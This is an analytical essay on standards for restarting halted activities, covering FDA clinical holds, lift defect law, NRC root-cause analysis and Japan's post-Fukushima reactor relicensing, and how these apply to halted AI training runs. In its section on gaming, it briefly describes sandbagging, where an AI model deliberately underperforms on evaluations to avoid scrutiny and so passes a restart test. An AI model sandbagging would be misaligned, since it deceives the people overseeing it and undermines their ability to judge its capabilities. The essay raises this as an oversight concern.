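# Fixing the Cause or Passing a Full New Review: Two Standards for Restarting a Halted Activity, and Which Suits Frontier AI Training

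## What a restart standard decides

A restart standard specifies what an operator must show, and to whom, before a halted activity may resume. A halt is an order or decision that stops a previously allowed activity, as when a regulator suspends a drug trial, a government shuts down reactors, or a company stops an AI training run. Every halt involves a decision about when to stop and another, usually made later and under more pressure, about what would justify starting again.

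Lawyers and engineers have worked mostly on stopping activities rather than restarting them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides stopping into four questions: which interruptions are technically possible, who may order one, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which any passer-by may press without expertise. Pressing it does not determine when the escalator may run again. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume.

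Regulators in other fields have set very different standards for restarting a halted activity. The US Food and Drug Administration lifts a clinical hold, its order stopping a drug trial, once the trial's sponsor corrects the problems that led to it. After the Fukushima accident, Japan required its reactors to pass a complete review against new rules before restarting. The choice between these approaches became relevant to AI in 2026, when developers halted some of their own training.

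### Two standards

Under *cause-specific remedy*, the reviewer checks only whether the operator has fixed the faults named in the halt. Under *full relicensing*, the reviewer checks whether the whole activity meets a complete set of requirements, usually a new one. "Relicensing" here refers to the breadth of the review, so an operator can go through it without having lost its licence.

| | Cause-specific remedy | Full relicensing |
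|---|---|---|
| Questions the review may open | The faults named in the halt, and their causes | Any part of the activity |
| Yardstick | The rules in force when the halt began | A complete set of requirements, usually new |
| Who must prove what | The authority names the faults; the operator shows that it has resolved each one | The operator shows that everything complies; the authority need not name a fault |
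| Faults unrelated to the halt | Routine supervision deals with them after restart | They block the restart until the operator corrects them |

The restart standard decides who bears the burden of proof, which probably matters most to the people involved. Under cause-specific remedy, any part of the activity that the authority did not name keeps its old approval, so the operator does not have to prove it safe. Under full relicensing, any part that nobody has shown to be safe is a reason to keep the activity halted.

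These features usually occur together, but not always. A review might cover everything and still use the old rules, or apply one new rule to one component. An authority can also apply either standard through a *staged restart*, allowing a small step first and asking for more evidence before each larger one.

### A lift with a failed door sensor

Much of the difficulty in cause-specific remedy is deciding what counts as the cause. Suppose an office lift starts moving with its doors still a hand's width open. Nobody falls. The building manager switches the lift off, and an engineer finds that a corroded contact made the door sensor signal "closed" regardless of the doors' position.

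The corroded contact is the *immediate cause*. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines this as "the most obvious reason why an adverse event happens". The *root cause* is the failing from which the other failings follow, and according to HSE it is generally one of management, planning or organisation. Here it might be a maintenance contract under which nobody ever tested the door sensors. The workbook compares the causes of an accident to a row of dominoes, in which removing the last one prevents only that sequence but removing the first can prevent a whole series of accidents. If the manager replaces the contact and leaves the contract alone, the new contact will corrode as well.

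Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply a stricter test to power plants whose performance has slipped. *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) lists four conditions that a valid root cause generally meets: the problem would not have occurred without it, correcting it will stop the problem from recurring, correcting it will also stop similar problems, and it is specific enough that the operator can realistically correct it. The maintenance contract meets all four. The corroded contact fails the third, because replacing it does nothing for the next neglected part, and "carelessness" fails the fourth because it is not specific enough.

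"Fix the cause" may mean a ten-minute repair or a rewritten contract, and an operator that wants its lift back in service has a reason to prefer the repair. *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), an NRC inspection procedure, lists common mistakes in root cause analysis, including defining the scope too narrowly, stopping at an intermediate cause, and giving as a cause something that only restates the effect in other words.

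Two more terms describe how far a problem reaches. *Extent of condition* is how far the same fault, or the same kind of fault, is present elsewhere, such as in the sensors on the other floors or in the second lift across the lobby. *Extent of cause*, which NRC treats separately, is how far the root cause may have produced different faults elsewhere. A contract that left out the door sensors may also have left out the brakes. In the procedure's nuclear example, a plant's safety injection system had a misalignment, and the fire protection staff noticed that the fire suppression systems relied on the same tagging and alignment method. They reported this so that the plant could change the control procedure for those systems and train the staff who ran them.

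Now suppose the engineer also finds that the alarm button in the lift car doesn't work because of a manufacturing flaw, which has no causal link to the door sensor or the contract. Even the most thorough cause-specific remedy would not require the alarm to be fixed before the lift restarts, but full relicensing would.

British law on lifting equipment has elements of both approaches. Regulation 10, *Reports and defects*, of *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* requires a cause-specific remedy. It bars an employer who has received notice of a dangerous defect from using the equipment "before the defect is rectified". For some defects the bar takes effect only after a specified time, so the employer has a deadline for the repair instead of having to stop immediately. The same regulations also require broader checks. Equipment that carries people and is liable to dangerous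 deterioration must have a "thorough examination" at least every six months, unless a competent person has drawn up a different schedule. It must have another after any exceptional circumstances liable to jeopardise its safety. HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* describes this as a systematic and detailed examination of the equipment and its safety-critical parts by a competent person, who then writes a report. The examination is as broad as full relicensing but doesn't apply a new standard. To add one, a legislator would have to change the rules, for example by requiring two independent sensors on every door, and keep the lift shut until it met them.

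### Four kinds of trigger

A *trigger* is the event or finding that causes a halt, and it need not involve a broken rule. In Britain, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice based on a reasonable belief that there is a risk of serious personal injury, even if no one has broken the law, according to HSE's *Types of notice*. The notice stops the activity until someone has fixed the problems it specifies.

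The corroded sensor is a *defect*, something that no longer does what its design or the rules require. An *accident* is harm that has already happened. The two may share a cause, and HSE's workbook says that pure luck often determines whether a dangerous circumstance becomes a near miss or an accident. They differ in what people know when the activity is halted. After an accident the cause may be unknown, so an investigation has to come before any remedy.

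*New knowledge about a hazard* does not change the equipment. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common type of lift rope cracks years earlier than engineers believed. Every lift with that rope still complies with its rules, but the rules are wrong. "Fix the cause" still has some meaning here, since the ropes can be replaced, but nobody can say which replacement is good enough without writing a new requirement, at least for ropes.

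The NRC makes a similar distinction in its procedures. Its *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) covers reactors shut down because of significant performance or operational concerns, while a separate chapter, *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025), covers reactors in extended shutdown for reasons unrelated to performance.

The fourth kind of trigger is a *capability*. It has no good parallel in lifts, and explaining it requires a few terms from AI.

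### Training, and what a capability trigger is

An AI model is a computer program, and most AI models today learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Training* is this learning process, and a *training run* is one episode of it, in which software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its response to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and post-training, which refines its abilities and behaviour. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is one post-training method. In an RL run, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and the software adjusts it according to how the attempts score.

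A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw in software. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the system can reach.

A *capability trigger* is a finding that a model can, or may be able to, do something dangerous enough to require a halt, whether or not any harm has occurred. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which makes recommendations for a single large project to build AI with general, human-like ability, calls such abilities "tripwire capabilities". If a model reached one, the project would halt development or deployment until it had effective mitigations in place. Before training resumed, the technical teams would present the board with a safety case, which is a structured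 argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

"Fix the cause" has a clear meaning for the door sensor, because the lift departed from its design and a repair returns it to that design. A dangerously capable model has no such fault to repair. It may have learned exactly what its developer was trying to teach it, and the skill at finding software flaws that helps attackers also helps defenders.

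The NRC's four conditions are hard to apply to a dangerous capability in a model. The cause would be whatever had to be absent for the capability not to have appeared, which is presumably the training that made the model good at programming in general. Saying that the model is dangerous because it is so capable only restates the effect. Correcting the cause would mean removing the capability, and a developer may be unable to remove it cleanly, or unwilling to, since it is often part of what makes the model useful.

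Under its guidance, the NRC does not accept lightning as the root cause of a problem at a plant, because the operator cannot prevent the next strike, but it may accept the operator's failure to prepare for lightning. By analogy, a developer could instead take the capability as given and call the missing safeguard the root cause, so that fixing the cause would mean containing the capability. A capability trigger can rest on a finding only that the model *may* be able to do something, so a developer might also seek a restart by using better evaluations to show that it cannot.

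Proving that the cause of a halt has been fixed is different from passing a full new review, and developers do not always specify in their commitments which standard they would have to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by the AI company Magic to pause development, in the worst case, until the dangerous capability "has been mitigated or contained". This wording leaves open how much mitigation would be enough and who would judge it.

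Restarting a training run also differs from restarting a lift because the resumed run keeps changing the model. The lift that returns to service is the one the engineer examined, but evidence gathered during a training halt will soon describe an outdated version of the model.

### Three measures

*Speed* is the time from the halt to permission to resume. Measuring it takes two dates, and a staged restart needs a third, for the return to full operation. A shorter halt is not always better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI developer that has promised both to keep its hazard below a ceiling and to meet a deadline. In the model, a useful pause must begin before any violation, last long enough for safety research to protect the development that follows, and finish within the developer's lead. In one worked example, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of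 learning, but the lead allows only 12, so no pause succeeds. The figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a halt can outlast the developer's lead and still be too short to help.

*Thoroughness* is how much of what could cause serious harm the reviewers examined before the restart. The record of a case should show whether they stopped at the immediate cause or also examined the root cause, the extent of condition and parts unconnected with the trigger, and whether they looked for themselves. The NRC describes three levels of supplemental inspection, which make a rough scale. At the lowest level, inspectors challenge selected parts of the operator's analysis. At the middle level, they also assess the extent of condition independently. At the highest, they sample every key attribute of the affected areas of performance, including programmes that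 routine inspection does not cover. Another sign of thoroughness is how many unrelated faults came to light before the restart compared with after it.

*Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is to meet the test for restart without achieving the safety that the test is meant to show. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and the cars passed. Whether a restart standard is open to similar cheating depends on who chose the test, who produced the evidence, whether anyone independent repeated the measurements, and whether the problem came back after the operator had passed. Measuring only what raised the concern is a weak test. Some of the NRC's extra inspections begin when a performance indicator leaves its green band. Under NRC rules, the indicator's return to green is "insufficient" to end the extra oversight, and the operator must also successfully complete the inspection.

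With AI, the model as well as the operator may game a restart test. Perez points out that Volkswagen's managers and engineers were behind its scheme, not the cars. An AI model, however, can itself perform below its abilities on an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions, which Bengio and colleagues list as *sandbagging*. A model that sandbags could pass a restart test that its developer had designed and run in good faith.

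## FDA clinical holds: answering the listed deficiencies

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. It covers the drug's manufacture, the animal studies and the planned trial. The *sponsor*, who takes responsibility for the trial, may be a company, a university or a single doctor. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days of receiving the application, the trial may begin. The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, which can also suspend a trial already under way.

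FDA's rules for clinical holds are in section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). FDA's current web page, *IND Application Procedures*, describes the same procedure.

### From the grounds to the hold letter

Phase 1 trials are usually a drug's first tests in people. The FDA may hold one on any of five grounds:

- Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
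- The doctors running the trial lack the training or experience for it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what is known about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The application contains too little information to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease and shuts out men or women who could have children because of a possible reproductive risk.

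The same grounds apply to the later Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which also test whether the drug works. The FDA may also put these trials on hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

The fourth ground lets the FDA stop a trial without finding that anything is dangerous. *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived FDA handbook page, described a hold as the agency's response when it does not believe, "or cannot confirm", that a study can proceed without unreasonable risk. A sponsor can sometimes fix such a deficiency by supplying information, without changing the drug or the trial.

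FDA's current page gives examples of more concrete deficiencies. A product may contain impurities that suggest a health hazard, or may not stay chemically stable for the length of the trial. The sponsor may plan to dose every participant at once, even though the drug has a high potential for sudden, unpredictable reactions. Each example implies a specific remedy, such as purifying the product or staggering doses across participants.

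If a trial has not started, a hold means nobody may receive the drug. In a trial under way, the sponsor must stop enrolling participants and should take existing ones off the drug, unless the FDA permits them to continue for their own safety. The FDA may allow this where the likely benefit outweighs the risk of further treatment, according to *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health. A *partial* hold stops only some of the work, such as one trial or the part involving one age group.

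Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can then impose the hold by telephone with a brief reason, but must send a written explanation within 30 days. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), an internal manual of the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug centre), requires staff to list in this letter both the reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. The letter therefore largely serves as a restart standard, because it sets out what the sponsor has to show.

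### The complete response and the 30-day clock

To end the hold, the sponsor asks in writing for the FDA to lift it and submits a *complete response*, which answers every deficiency in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, either lifting the hold or explaining why the hold remains.

Under the drug centre's manual, a response is complete if it has *addressed* all the deficiencies, even if it has not *resolved* them. A sponsor might answer a question about toxicity with a poor animal study. That response could be complete and start the clock, but the FDA could still reject it. The clock does not start if the sponsor leaves a question unanswered.

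| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation of the hold | FDA | 30 days from the start of the hold |
| Complete response | Sponsor | None |
| Notice that a response is incomplete | FDA | 14 days at the drug centre, 30 at the biologics centre |
| Written decision on a complete response | FDA | 30 days from receipt |
| Restart | Sponsor | Only after the FDA has given notice that the trial may proceed |

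FDA's biologics centre, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies. Its staff procedure, FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), sets its limit for incomplete responses.

The sponsor has no deadline for responding, but if every trial under an application has been on hold for a year or more, the FDA may make the application inactive. The sponsor first gets a chance to argue against this.

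The agency's 30-day deadline is not absolute. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) says that the reviewing division may restart the 30-day period if the sponsor sends more material during the review. The guidance also sets a target of answering at least 90% of complete responses on time in fiscal years 1999 to 2002. Reviewers who expect to miss the deadline are supposed to telephone the sponsor and discuss their progress.

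A new application takes effect if the FDA does not respond within 30 days, but a trial on hold must stay stopped until the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may proceed, even if the agency misses its deadline. This rule protects participants from a trial restarting only because the agency was slow, but it also makes the sponsor bear the delay.

The director of the division that reviews the application, or someone acting for the director, usually lifts the hold. The drug centre allows only division directors or acting division directors to impose, keep or lift a hold. At the biologics centre, the clinical division director makes the final decision and signs the letter. So the official who decides whether the sponsor has done enough generally holds the same post as the one who ordered the halt. A sponsor that disputes the reasons for a hold can ask the agency to reconsider.

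### Two ways to satisfy the agency

The clause on resumption gives a sponsor two routes to a restart. The sponsor can fix the problems that the FDA listed, or it can show that the trial may go ahead for some other reason, which the clause covers with the words "otherwise satisfies the agency".

On the first route, the sponsor repairs something. It might replace an unqualified investigator, correct the brochure or add a blood test to the trial plan. The second route covers cases with nothing to repair. Suppose a participant has a seizure and the FDA puts the trial on hold because the drug may be responsible. If the sponsor then finds a scan from before the first dose that shows a brain tumour, it may be able to satisfy the agency that the drug did not cause the seizure.

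A sponsor may therefore answer a clinical hold without fixing the suspected fault, by showing that the fault does not exist or that the risk is acceptable for some other reason. This is a slightly looser form of cause-specific remedy. The phrase "otherwise satisfies" sets no standard of proof, so much depends on the division director's judgement.

### How long the list can grow

The hold letter can go well beyond the event that prompted it. After a single bad reaction, reviewers may ask how the company made the batch, whether the animal studies covered the dose and whether doctors were monitoring the right organs. Reviewers can easily raise such questions because insufficient information is itself a ground for a hold, and it can cover almost any gap that bears on risk.

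The list can also grow after the sponsor has answered it. Under the rules of both the biologics centre and the drug centre, a hold continues if the response leaves any listed deficiency unresolved or if reviewers find new deficiencies in the response. A sponsor that submits a new manufacturing process to remove an impurity might then have to answer questions about that process. This makes the review more thorough, because a remedy can create new hazards, but the sponsor cannot be sure that answering the original list will end the hold.

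Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, made a similar complaint in *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. He said sponsors had to provide the equivalent of "a mini new drug application" just to be allowed to run more tests, and that some trials never came off hold after three, four or five rounds of questions. He was talking mainly about new applications. If he is right, repeated questions can turn a narrow standard into something close to a full review.

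Some FDA rules, however, keep the process focused on the deficiencies that justified the hold. Staff must put "nonhold" issues, which are concerns too minor to justify a hold, in a clearly marked part of the letter or in a separate one. In its guidance, the FDA tells sponsors to answer those issues separately from the complete response. The drug centre also instructs reviewers not to raise deficiencies at this stage that would matter only in an application to sell the drug.

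An unrelated fault can therefore block a restart, but only if it is serious enough to justify a hold on its own. In the lift example, a second faulty door sensor would justify a hold, but the broken alarm button would probably be a nonhold issue.

### Why the FDA wanted an informal procedure

The FDA wrote the hold procedure into its regulations in 1987 and answered its critics in the preamble, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Some had asked for 48 hours' notice before a safety hold and longer notice before any other hold. One wanted the FDA to delay any hold that did not involve participants' safety or rights until the sponsor had used up every appeal, including a formal hearing.

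The FDA refused to run a hearing before each hold because its reviewers had too little time. A trial could begin 30 days after the sponsor gave notice, and once it was running, the sponsor could significantly change its direction or scope without telling the FDA in advance. The agency accepted that the procedure was informal but argued that the nature of the process required this.

The same informality helped sponsors when a hold was lifted. The FDA agreed that someone acting for the division director could release a trial, and could do so by telephone. It also agreed to keep holds narrow. When a commenter asked whether the agency would stop a study with six investigators because one was unqualified, the FDA replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part.

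The agency required itself to show, before imposing a hold over a trial's design, that the defect was critical to the study's purpose. It described this requirement as a guarantee against holds for trivial or easily corrected problems. In Phase 1, it chose to review only safety and leave the design to the sponsor, to avoid impeding early research. It admitted that some poorly designed trials might go ahead as a result.

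Until the late 1990s, the regulation set no deadline for the FDA to respond to a sponsor's request to lift a hold. Congress set a 30-day limit in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, signed in November 1997. The FDA added the limit to its own rules in *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998).

The 1998 rule also deleted a sentence that had let sponsors, where the terms of a hold allowed it, make the required correction and restart without hearing from the FDA. The agency deleted it because it no longer matched agency practice. The agency reasoned that a problem small enough for a sponsor to correct unsupervised did not call for a hold at all. Sponsors could no longer certify their own corrections, but the rule gave them a deadline for the FDA's reply.

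### How often, why and for how long

Most new applications are never put on hold. The drug centre received 1,410 in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The rate for cancer drugs was about the same. The blog Awesome Capital (2024), citing an FDA analysis, reports that the agency held 75 of the 956 products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017, and that two-thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun. The rate was higher for drugs made from plants. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 such applications received through 2020, about a quarter of which were on hold or withdrawn at the end of their first review.

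These figures leave out cases that the FDA and the sponsor settled by talking. According to the agency's 2000 guidance, discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring.

About half of the 125 holds from 2013 involved product quality problems, about half involved clinical problems, and just under a third involved inadequate animal toxicology. The FDA cited more than one of these types of problem in 39 cases. Nearly all of the clinical problems were missing safeguards in the trial plan, such as rules for when to stop dosing, and only a handful were known dangers that the plan did not address.

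Holds on cell and gene therapies look different, partly because many interrupt trials already under way. Harish Venkatesh of the University of Southern California analysed a sample of 94 holds from January 2020 to January 2024, reported in CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024). Of these, 48 were for clinical reasons, 27 for manufacturing reasons and 19 for preclinical reasons. Among 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, the most common trigger was an adverse event or a death, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the trial protocol as the remedy.

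The length of a hold is harder to establish. Of the 125 new applications held in 2013, 64 became active within a year, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). Sponsors had withdrawn some of the other 61, and the rest were still on hold. The median leaves out every hold that outlasted the year, so the typical wait was longer than 111 days.

The FDA had lifted about 80% of the 33 cell and gene therapy holds by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. The consultancy Health Advances (2023) puts the average hold for such therapies at 158 days and the median at 115. Some have lasted more than 19 months, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2024). Nobody can tell from these samples how many holds never end, because some that were still in place will have ended later, and some sponsors give up for commercial reasons before the FDA reaches a final view.

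The FDA's 30-day review is usually the smaller part of the wait. If a hold lasts 111 days and the agency accepts the first complete response, its final review takes at most about 30 days. During the other 80 or so, the FDA issues the hold letter and the sponsor does its own work, which may include new animal studies or a new batch of the drug. Each response that the FDA rejects adds another round. A sponsor may also lose interest. The FDA put Sanofi's experimental drug fedratinib on hold in 2013. The drug stayed on hold until another company, Impact Biomedicines, bought it in October 2017 and persuaded the agency to lift the hold, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018).

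Counts of all clinical holds conflict. Pink Sheet obtained figures showing 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022, up from 234 in 2018, and 115 at the biologics centre in calendar year 2022, for a total of 495. According to Awesome Capital, the *Wall Street Journal* counted 747 holds across the agency in 2022, using data from its own freedom of information request. The difference between fiscal and calendar years is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the two counts may define a hold differently. Both show a rise, at the drug centre or across the agency, but holds on cell and gene therapies fell by about half, from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022.

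### Two holds from trigger to release

The FDA keeps applications confidential, so outsiders learn about a particular hold mostly from the sponsor. Two holds on gene therapies show the two routes in the resumption clause.

Astellas, a Japanese drug company, was testing AT845 in adults with late-onset Pompe disease, an inherited disorder that weakens the muscles. The treatment uses a harmless virus to deliver a working copy of a gene. In June 2022, the FDA put the trial on hold after one participant developed peripheral sensory neuropathy, damage to the nerves that carry sensation. According to Health Advances, the agency said it had insufficient information to assess the risks to participants and asked for more about the event.

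Astellas submitted its complete response on 20 December 2022. The company told Clinical Leader, in the interview *Astellas Pharma*, that the response contained answers to the FDA's questions, an overview of the adverse event and a summary of its own root cause analysis of the neuropathy. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2023. The company had taken about six months to respond, and the FDA took about one month to review the response. Dosing did not restart at once because Astellas still had clinical and regulatory work to finish, and the company would not give a date for restarting.

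The second hold ended with a change to how the sponsor ran its trials. The US company bluebird bio was developing lovo-cel for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. In December 2021 the FDA imposed a partial hold covering patients under 18, because one such patient had persistent anaemia. The cause turned out to be an underlying genetic condition. The FDA lifted the hold after about a year, with procedures in place to screen patients in later trials for the condition, according to Clinical Leader.

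The case mixes the routes to some extent. New information about the patient explained the anaemia, and screening then dealt with the risk that this information had revealed. The sponsor did not have to change the therapy, only who would receive it, because the agency was judging the safety of the trial and not of the drug in every possible patient.

In both cases, the FDA asked a question about one patient's illness and lifted the hold once it accepted the answer. Neither hold led to a review of the whole programme against new rules.

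### Whose diagnosis is it?

In both cases the sponsor had a financial interest in the answer, and in the Astellas case it also carried out the root cause analysis. The sponsor runs the trial, holds the data and usually pays for any new experiments. Section 312.42 does not require the FDA to repeat a test or investigate the cause itself, whereas NRC inspectors check the extent of condition themselves in the more serious cases. A company that wanted to resume its trial could favour the diagnosis with the cheapest remedy, and an agency reading that company's report might not notice.

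The main defence is that the FDA writes the list. A sponsor cannot answer only the easy questions, because the review clock does not start until every deficiency is answered. Specialists in several fields read the response and can raise new deficiencies if the explanation is incoherent. Lying is also risky, because the FDA can move to terminate an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits required information, and termination ends every trial under it.

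After the FDA lifts a hold, the sponsor must still report any serious and unexpected adverse event associated with the drug, and the FDA can impose another hold if the problem returns. Failing to report promptly is a ground for termination. Lovo-cel's partial hold was its second hold. The FDA had already stopped work on it in 2021, after a participant was diagnosed with a bone marrow disorder.

These safeguards work better against a mistaken sponsor than against a dishonest one. The FDA chooses the questions, but the answers and most of the later warnings come from the sponsor. The harm from a wrong diagnosis of the problem is limited because a trial involves a known number of people under medical supervision, so a recurrence should show up as illness in someone whose doctors are watching for it.

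A drug's problems can still emerge after a hold is lifted. In January 2022 the FDA placed a partial hold on trials combining Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with an older drug in two blood diseases, and it lifted the hold that April. Gilead later abandoned magrolimab in blood cancers after seeing data on deaths, as Awesome Capital reports. The deaths don't prove that lifting the hold was a mistake, since they may have been unrelated to the problem that prompted it. But the FDA's decision settled only whether the trials could continue, and the evidence for abandoning the drug came from treating more patients.

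## Japan's reactors after Fukushima: meeting a complete set of new rules

To restart a reactor after the Fukushima accident, a Japanese operator had to show that the whole plant met requirements introduced after the reactor stopped. Nobody had found a fault in most of the reactors, so operators did not receive a list of problems to correct like the one in an FDA hold letter.

The accident began on 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant on Japan's north-east coast. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, then a tsunami disabled its emergency generators, batteries and switchboards. Without power, the staff could not cool the reactors. The cores overheated, and the hydrogen this produced exploded. About 150,000 people were still evacuees in 2013, according to the *Outline of Nuclear Regulation of Japan* (2015) by the Nuclear Regulation Authority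 (NRA), the regulator Japan set up after the accident. The NRA is separate from the American NRC.

### Idle reactors with valid licences

Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors produced about 30% of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The government asked one operator, Chubu Electric Power, to shut its Hamaoka plant, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Most of the other reactors still running stopped one by one for scheduled inspections and did not restart. By May 2012 none was running, though no single order had stopped them all.

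The operators generally kept their licences. In its 2015 outline, the NRA listed almost every idle reactor as "In Operation", although only two reactors had restarted under the new rules. The label evidently referred to a reactor's legal status, not whether it was producing electricity.

In June 2012, Japan's parliament amended the law on reactors to allow *backfitting*, which means applying new safety requirements to facilities approved under older ones. Until then Japan had no legal framework for doing so. The NRA opened that September, and its new requirements took effect on 8 July 2013. Shinsuke Yamanaka (2019), an NRA commissioner who later became its chairman, said in *Application of back-fitting rules* that a plant that falls short of these requirements "does not satisfy the preconditions for restarting operation".

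An operator therefore applied to change an installation it already had permission to run. Although this was formally an amendment, the NRA could examine any part of the plant, and the reactor stayed off until the NRA was satisfied with every part.

### Ohi in 2012: a restart before the rules existed

Kansai Electric Power restarted units 3 and 4 of its Ohi plant by a different route. It switched them on in July 2012, two months before the NRA existed and a year before the NRA's rules took effect. The NRA records only that they resumed "following a government decision".

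The decision rested on three conditions that Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda and three of his ministers set in April 2012. Kansai Electric needed equipment in place to keep a total loss of power from causing an accident like Fukushima's. It had to show that its fuel would survive an earthquake and tsunami as severe as those that struck Fukushima. It also had to commit to a timetable for further improvements.

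The evidence for the second condition was a *stress test*, a calculation of how far conditions could exceed a plant's design limits before its fuel was damaged. Government safety agencies reviewed the results before the ministers decided. Some of the larger works, including filtered vents and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre, could wait until after the restart.

These conditions were much closer to a cause-specific remedy than to full relicensing. The ministers were in effect checking the extent of condition, that is, whether the sequence of events at Fukushima (earthquake, tsunami, loss of power, loss of cooling) could also happen at Ohi. The fit is imperfect because the fault had appeared at another company's plant and a promise of future work satisfied part of the test.

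The two reactors ran until September 2013, two months after the new rules came into force, and then had to pass the full review like all the others. Kansai Electric had applied on 8 July 2013, the first possible day, and the reactors restarted in March and May 2018.

Ohi 3 is therefore a rare case of one reactor going through both standards. Kansai Electric submitted its stress test in late October 2011 and restarted the reactor about eight months later. Under the 2013 rules, the reactor restarted four years and eight months after the application. Part of the difference comes from construction work and the number of plants the NRA was reviewing at once, so the difference overstates how much longer the examination itself took.

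### What the 2013 rules added

The new requirements covered far more than protection against tsunamis. The comparison below draws on the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013).

| Subject | Before the accident | From July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami | Measures that the NRA judged insufficient | Protection against a wave larger than any on record |
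| Power from the grid | Two circuits, which did not have to be independent | Two independent circuits |
| Emergency generators | Two permanent units | Three permanent and two mobile units, with fuel for seven days |
| Batteries | One system lasting 30 minutes | Three systems, one of them mobile, each lasting 24 hours |
| Severe accidents | Left to the operator's discretion | Equipment and procedures to prevent core damage, protect the containment and limit any release |
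| Deliberate aircraft crash | No requirement | Dispersed mobile equipment and a separate backup facility |

The *containment* is the strong, sealed structure around a reactor that is meant to hold radioactive material in if the core fails.

Operators also had to plan for forest fires, tornadoes and flooding from inside the plant, and to survey every volcano within 160 kilometres. For earthquakes, they had to study the ground beneath the site in three dimensions, because some underground structures amplify shaking. From this and other evidence they calculated the *design basis ground motion*, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Much of a plant's design depends on that figure, so raising it can mean strengthening equipment throughout the site.

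The rule on geological faults puts a heavy burden of proof on operators. No building essential to safety may stand on an exposed fault that could move. The NRA counts a fault as capable of moving if the operator cannot rule out activity within roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. Where the rock layers from that period are missing or unclear, the operator must look back as far as 400,000 years.

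Much of what the new rules covered, including aircraft strikes and volcanic eruptions, had no part in the accident. The rules' breadth makes more sense given the root cause that investigators identified. Parliament's independent commission found that regulators had left severe accidents to the operators' discretion and had no power to apply new rules to old plants. If the regulation itself was at fault, fixing it meant writing a complete set of requirements, and the lack of a rule on volcanoes was another result of the same fault. The government could therefore regard the programme as fixing the cause, even though for each plant's owner it amounted to full relicensing.

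That argument explains why the rules had to be broad, but not why every reactor had to stay shut until it met them. Once the law had changed, Japan could have let reactors run while their owners worked to comply, as it did for some later rules.

### Three reviews, then inspections

An operator needs three decisions from the NRA, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *The flow of review and inspection for checking conformity* sets out. The three reviews run in parallel:

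- *Permission to change the installation* covers the basic design: the plant's location, structure and equipment, and whether the operator has the technical competence to run it.
- *Approval of the construction plan* covers the detailed design and the methods of quality control. The plan has to be consistent with the basic design.
- *Approval of the operational safety programme* covers how people will maintain and run the reactor and respond to a disaster.

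Inspectors then check that the operator has built what the plan describes. Until the facilities pass this pre-service inspection, the operator may use them only for the inspection tests. Inspectors also check whether staff follow the safety programme, at regular intervals and at specific stages such as fuel loading and reactor startup.

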